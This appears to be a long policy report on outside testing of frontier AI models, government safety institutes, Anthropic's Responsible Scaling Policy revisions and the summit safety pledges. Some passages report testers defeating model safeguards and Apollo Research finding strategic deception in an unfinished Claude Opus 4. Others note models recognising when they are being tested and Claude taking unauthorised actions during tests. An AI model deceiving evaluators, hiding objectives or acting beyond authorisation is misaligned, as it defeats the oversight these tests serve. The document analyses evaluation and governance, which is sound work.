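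Three days later, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that they had an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place. The UK government published this in *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit. The ten companies it lists, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing, but none promised to hand over a model. Britain's new AI Safety Institute had the most definite task, which was to be ready to evaluate the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. A UK government press release nevertheless presented the statement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their models' safety.

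The 2024 agreements finally matched specific developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a specific tester, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. But the announcement did not say what counted as a "major" model or how long before release the institute would get one. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they also made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

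### The first government tests

The British government expected access to models before any company had publicly agreed to it in writing. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that the UK institute still could not test most leading models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to that. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

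Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart. Anthropic's agreement with the US institute came in August, so that agreement cannot have been what first led Anthropic to submit a model to government testers. It may still explain why the US institute began testing models itself.

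The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together that autumn and published a joint report in November 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held. The US institute found that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Known attacks defeated its built-in safeguards in most cases. A second joint report, in December, covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the same kind of challenge.

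These reports gave outsiders much more information than the agreements required, including scores and comparisons with other models. Both came out after the models did, too late to help the public object to a release, though they could still inform customers. The testers stressed that they had limited time and resources.

### What survived the end of the executive order

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, so we can examine which practices had depended on it.

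The legal duty to report test results ended. Trump considered it overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. It is not publicly known whether any company kept reporting results voluntarily.

Government testing continued after the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned its attention towards national security. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That total includes tests done after release, so the number of pre-release tests was smaller.

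The reporting duty therefore wasn't what kept developers cooperating with government testers, since cooperation spread to more companies in 2025 instead of fading. The order deserves more credit for helping to create the tester, because the government set up the US institute following the order. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, traces the current testing process to the Biden administration, which modelled it on safety institutes abroad. The new administration kept the institute but changed its purpose.

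Developers also have their own reasons to take part. Government specialists can test for threats that a company may not be able to study, sometimes in classified facilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI sees some benefit in the tests, although it may also prefer a friendly federal tester to stricter regulation.

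Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have done more than any earlier document to revive formal federal review. According to CIO Dive, the administration changed course because the model's debut forced it to reconsider the government's role in evaluating AI. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It asks developers of "covered frontier models" to give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier proposal had allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long.

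The order's 30-day window is more specific than anything in the 2024 announcement, but taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the time is too short.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google used outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept a government tester waiting. It released the model on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version and opened it to free users within days. It published no model card at the time. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model's safety and would publish a card when the model left the experimental stage.

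A short model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. A fuller account of tests for dangerous capabilities followed on 28 April and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its safety promises. They cited the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, under which companies agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. They objected that Google's report was late and did not name the outside testers, and asked Google to set a timetable for future reports.

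Google DeepMind replied in a statement to Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said the UK institute and other outsiders, including the private testers Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5. But it also told Time that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

Google's claim to have used outside testers was accurate, but it did not address the complaint about timing. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the late model card, since free users could already use the model and the label did not reduce any risk it posed. Google had a better defence in the wording of its promises. The White House text, for example, sets no deadline for reports on new models.

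Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. At launch in November 2025, it published a model card and said that the UK institute had received early access. The letter may have contributed, but so may the EU code of practice, which Google had signed by then, and California's frontier AI law, which had already passed.

### Government testers in late 2026

The US centre has more agreements than in 2024, but it is less independent and publishes less. Its latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, which Congress had begun asking about in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

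The White House has also become more closely involved in the centre's work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. ABC News later reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political pressure could change or mute the centre's findings, while others think that access to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would struggle to notice whether pressure had affected the findings.

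The centre now says little in public, but on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. Published methods help other testers, but they don't show how a particular model performed.

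The new federal review is even harder to follow. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of its tests of models' hacking abilities. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House then decided to show the framework only to selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, CBS News, 2026).

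Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to defend. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company that did volunteer gave the government the full 30 days.

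According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review applies only to closed models, which stay under their developers' control. This limit is odd because early testing is more valuable for open-weight models. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it if a problem emerges later, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

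Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This would take more time, but it would add a second opinion to a process the public cannot inspect.

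Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests the most advanced models, but its access depends on developers' goodwill and partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

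### Time and access

A tester who gets a model shortly before launch may find obvious problems but have no time to investigate them. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, while earlier testers had been given months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation can run a fixed list of questions faster, but it helps less when a tester has to work out what caused an unexpected result.

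The kind of access matters as much as the time allowed for testing. According to NIST, the US centre often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, it may be unable to, or a safeguard that an attacker could defeat may be blocking the answer. Testers can find out which by testing the model without the safeguard, and can measure how well the safeguard works by leaving it on.

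Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI have also gained more access to models before release. But they mostly study a model's behaviour, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). Seeing a model succeed at a task is often enough to show that it has an ability, but behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout the test gives the same answers as a model without one.

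Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let testers examine a model's internal activity too. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns in that activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results may not hold for a new model that deceives in a different way, and Seth and Sankarapu say that these methods aren't mature enough to be conclusive. Outside testers also usually lack the access needed to try them.

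The problem is getting worse because models more often recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. It also observes that some evaluators have begun to shift towards national security work. That may give them better access to governments but reduce their attention to risks that interest security agencies less, such as bias.

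Reviewing a company's documents differs from testing its models, because the reviewer depends on the tests that the company chose to run. Anthropic's policy, for instance, provides for outside review of its risk reports.

### When findings change a release

The clearest public evidence that outside testers influenced developers is that developers fixed flaws the testers found. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the US centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the UK institute had submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to changes.

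Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Government testers had found a way around its safeguards that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic said it restructured the safeguards as a result. These accounts are better evidence than a general statement that testing was useful because they describe specific flaws and repairs, though companies have an interest in appearing responsive. But both accounts concern safeguards, and neither company said it had postponed a launch.

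Apollo Research came closer to affecting a release itself. In early 2025 it tested an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. In May, Anthropic published the advice in the finished model's system card and said further training had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic never released the version Apollo had tested. But its own staff had seen related problems, and developers routinely keep training unfinished models, so Anthropic might have made the same changes without Apollo.

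Before the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, the joint testers told Anthropic that they could usually get past the model's built-in safeguards, but Anthropic released it anyway. That may have been reasonable, since the model was no better at hacking than its strongest rival and Anthropic could add protections around it. No document had specified a test result that would have required Anthropic to delay the release.

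In 2026 the US government began to restrict releases directly. In June, citing security concerns, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch, and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff about plans for a limited rollout. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration took a stronger step with Anthropic, requiring it to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

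These interventions had more effect on who could use a model than any published outside test did. But it is unclear whether a test prompted either of them. The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices while the administration was still building its testing framework. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The framework that followed in August might contain such rules, but only some companies have seen it.

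## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to set out in advance when it would hold back a model. It was the first safety framework published by any AI company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI. Under the policy's central rule, if a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to delay training or release until specified safeguards were in place.

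The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the chatbots of the time and ASL-3 to more capable models that could do serious harm if misused. Anthropic described both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

Such a rule works only if the company notices a threshold before crossing it. Anthropic therefore promised to test its models every three months, and whenever their effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests also had to leave a safety margin equal to sixfold further growth. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability,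 and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. The missing margin matters much more than the three-day delay, because without it nobody can tell how much warning a test gives. Anthropic decided that the science was not good enough to predict such margins and dropped the requirement. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

### Biological weapons, from threshold to safeguards

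Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Before 2026, the equivalent threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

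Version 2.0, from October 2024, required Anthropic to make the case that each model was far enough from the threshold, rather than rely on a list of tests chosen in advance. By 2025 Anthropic could no longer make that case for biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, though a model that answers exam questions about viruses may still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

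In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but in February 2026 it still described the evidence as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. The safeguards came in two sets, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights.

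Anthropic had published a plan for both the previous October. Under the plan for misuse, a request about growing a dangerous pathogen would first go through a classifier, a separate AI model trained to recognise harmful content. Another classifier would score Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, so the system could stop the answer partway. Slower monitors would then check the conversations again, with a cheap model screening them and a stronger one examining any that looked suspicious. If someone found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, staff would retrain the classifiers against it. Vetted users with a good reason to ask could get looser filters.

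The security plan required more than one person to approve access to the model weights, allowed only approved software on staff computers, and included fake weights as bait for thieves.

### Whether the policy forced the work

When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy in February 2026, it counted these safeguards as a success and wrote that it had developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy that month, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak on these topics without something very similar to the policy.

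Karnofsky's explanation is mostly about coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and make sure partners selling access to Claude ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities. The policy gave them a shared target and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of seeing that they met it.

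He is less enthusiastic about the policy's effect on security. He thinks it led to more security work but also to confusion about what ASL-3 required. He is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved so much effort. As an insider, he had reasons to defend both the old policy and his decision to replace it, but he also names the old policy's failures, which makes the rest of his account more credible.

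The October 2024 plan supports his account. Anthropic published it under the heading "Planned ASL-3 Safeguards" seven months before activating the safeguards, so the company had linked the classifiers to the policy in advance. The filters also annoyed paying customers, so commercial motives are a poor explanation for their strictness. The outside evidence is weaker. Government testers attacked the safeguards in 2025 and found a way round them, which confirms that the safeguards existed, but the testers had no reason to investigate why Anthropic had built them.

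Other developers also added protections against biological misuse in 2025. Some may have followed Anthropic's example, but a company worried about being blamed for an attack would probably have built some kind of filter even without a policy. The policy therefore better explains how strong Anthropic's filters were and when it introduced them than why it built them at all.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it had to meet, in version 2.2 of the policy, on 14 May 2025, about a week before activation. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. The argument is fair, but it would have been more convincing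 a year earlier. Still, the amendment suggests that staff took the policy seriously, since a company that ignored its policy would not have needed to correct it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also claims that its policy encouraged other developers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

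All three documents name dangerous abilities, set levels for them and tie stronger safeguards to the higher levels, but they differ in their terms. OpenAI rated risks from low to critical, Google DeepMind wrote of "critical capability levels", and neither used Anthropic's term "safety levels". The shared structure is decent evidence of a common origin, but that origin need not be Anthropic. Karnofsky worked with the evaluator METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of such policies, so rival companies could have taken it directly from METR.

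The British government was another influence. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. In its reply that October, OpenAI said it was writing a "risk-informed development policy", which became the Preparedness Framework. The government's own guidance, published at about the same time, recommended "responsible capability scaling". That phrase is so close to the title of Anthropic's policy that some of the government's influence probably began with Anthropic and METR. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish such documents.

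In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way Anthropic's practices could spread to other companies. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for staff, but he doesn't connect it to OpenAI's framework or Google DeepMind's.

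Anthropic probably influenced the form of OpenAI's framework and may have hastened it. The evidence that it influenced Google DeepMind is weaker, because Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's, which left time for several other causes. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's policy, but they don't trace what each company borrowed.

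### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which removed the rule that had made the original famous.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Training or release must wait | No general promise to wait |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
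| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months |
| Future work | Broad standards for later safety levels | A public roadmap of dated, non-binding goals |

Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which concluded that the strongest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

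Anthropic's experience with biological risks had also weakened the original plan. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, for a long period it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Meanwhile, governments were becoming more interested in competition than in safety.

Williams and Freund also describe how a strict rule can corrupt the risk assessment it depends on, a problem Karnofsky stresses too. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger enormous costs or a halt, staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't.

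Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and its requirement, just as the requirement was about to apply. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not simply avoided the work.

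### The charge of a broken promise

Many people understood the policy as a promise to stop if safeguards fell behind, and some say Anthropic's employees told them so in private. Karnofsky calls the commitment to pause "implied" and wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of one. But Anthropic was more explicit in the policy's change log, where it still describes version 2.0 as keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

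Defenders of the change point to an escape clause that had always been in the policy. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition would not have qualified. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

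Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. That is right about the 2024 text, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because Anthropic didn't invoke the clause. It changed the policy in advance, writing that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old rule until a competitor met the clause's conditions. Karnofsky accepts that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought the old requirements were already distorting the company's safety work.

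Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny that a frank risk report will not. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not keep. They also credit Anthropic for keeping its existing safeguards and covering unreleased models in its reports.

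They also list promises Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. They argue that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

They also worried that other companies would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own promises. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Version 3.0 can't have started this trend, because OpenAI had already given itself room in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

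### Reports, goals and four more versions

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the company's directors. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

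Under version 3.4, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public risk report. It no longer has to show the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but at least 200 employees must see it.

The promised reports have appeared on schedule so far. The first came out with version 3.0 in February 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is dated August and covers Mythos 5 and another model identified only as "Model 2". It describes the company's models as of 15 July, and version 3.4 requires publication within 30 days of that date. If Anthropic kept to that rule, the report was published by 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline. The next is due by February 2027.

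The roadmap's goals are not binding, but some are precise enough for an outsider to see what would count as success. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all of Anthropic's bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Earlier in the year it had also launched its planned research projects on ambitious security and completed an internal report on data retention. Anthropic chose these goals and judged the results itself, so early completion may mean either good work or easy targets. It had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would reach the jailbreak goal, which is slight evidence that the target was not easy.

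### The research threshold

The new policy faced a serious test within nine months, over its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and automation seems likely to bring further acceleration.

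Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which together increase effective compute ninefold. At double speed, a year would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough by itself, because twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

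In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It gave METR a private version of the report and other unpublished data, although the policy did not yet require an outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but said the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish them.

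Most of the researchers closest to the question, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private report, thought it looked from the public evidence as if Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Outsiders can't settle the matter because most of the evidence is secret. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. The redactions mean that the public has to trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR is more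 independent.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects.

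Under the old policy, doubling the pace of progress was the higher of the two research thresholds. Crossing it required security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by severely limiting its releases. The new policy requires Anthropic to pursue its security research, keep and analyse central records of all critical development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and submit its risk reports to outside review. Protection against state-backed thieves is now a recommendation to the industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, it had no general duty to stop when it crossed one of its most important thresholds in November.

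### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

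The policy almost certainly did not require the delay. Version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

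Given the November filing, Anthropic would arguably soon have such a model. But Amodei wrote in the same essay that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence of a safe lead. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have claimed that all its competitors have their risks under control. Amodei described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as a demonstration of principles he wants Congress to adopt.

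The policy may still have influenced the decision. Its recommendations for the research threshold, which Anthropic had declared met 20 days earlier, include security for model weights and evidence of alignment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October roadmap also set a goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

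Other causes fit the timing at least as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued in September that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic had also just paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited that pause, and a similar one at OpenAI, to the open letter Pacing the Frontier, which both companies had endorsed. Both of Anthropic's training pauses came after it had dropped its general promise to pause.

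The November delay may also be smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer halt, but it praised Amodei's separate trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Using its model, the group estimated that continuing this rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

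One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. That is some reassurance, but only the company's original training schedule could show whether the run would have started in November.

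## The summit pledges to publish safety frameworks

In September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection replied later.

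The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas that the request covered. One was "responsible capability scaling", which is roughly what companies now put in safety frameworks. A company would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to tell about them, and how dangerous a model would have to be before work slowed or stopped. The government also published 42 suggested practices on the day of the replies, and noted that they were voluntary.

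Before the summit opened, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the replies with the 42 practices. A group of 15 researchers gave each reply two points for each practice it met, one for each it may have met and none for the rest.

| Company | Score | Scaling policy in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's |
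| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

The reviewers describe these figures as the share of practices met, which is too generous. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 of 84 points, which it could have earned by clearly meeting only 27 of the 42 practices (64%) and perhaps meeting the other 15. However, the companies may not have seen the practices before they replied. Anthropic lost points on training data because it seems to have thought the government was asking about users' data. All six companies met the practice of doing safety research, but the reviewers suspected that its wording was too broad.

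In *Thoughts on the AI safety summit company policies*, Soares and Gray (2023) found none of the policies adequate and doubted that written replies could reveal much. For example, they couldn't tell whether it mattered that one company's maximum reward for reporting flaws was $15,000 and another's was $20,000. They wanted independent panels to assess the risk from each company's actual behaviour.

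The government had not set a deadline for companies without a scaling policy to write one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished theirs before the next summit, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not.

### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, gives the full text. The companies promised to:

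- publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10–11 February 2025
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they chose them
- set out how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so
- give public reasons if they later changed their approach.

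This pledge was firmer than the Bletchley request or the White House commitments, because anyone could check on 10 February whether a company had published a framework. The contents were harder to check. The thresholds were supposed to be clear enough to show whether a model had crossed them, but each company chose its own without needing approval, so it could keep the promise by setting a threshold that no model would reach for years.

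Much of the pledges' text was borrowed. One paragraph lists "current best practices" that match the eight White House commitments, in the same order. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, traces the idea of the frameworks to the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted and published before they made the pledges.

Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific review prepared for the summit, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the time, called the pledge close to the best available but expressed concern that hardly anyone checked what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them.

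### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

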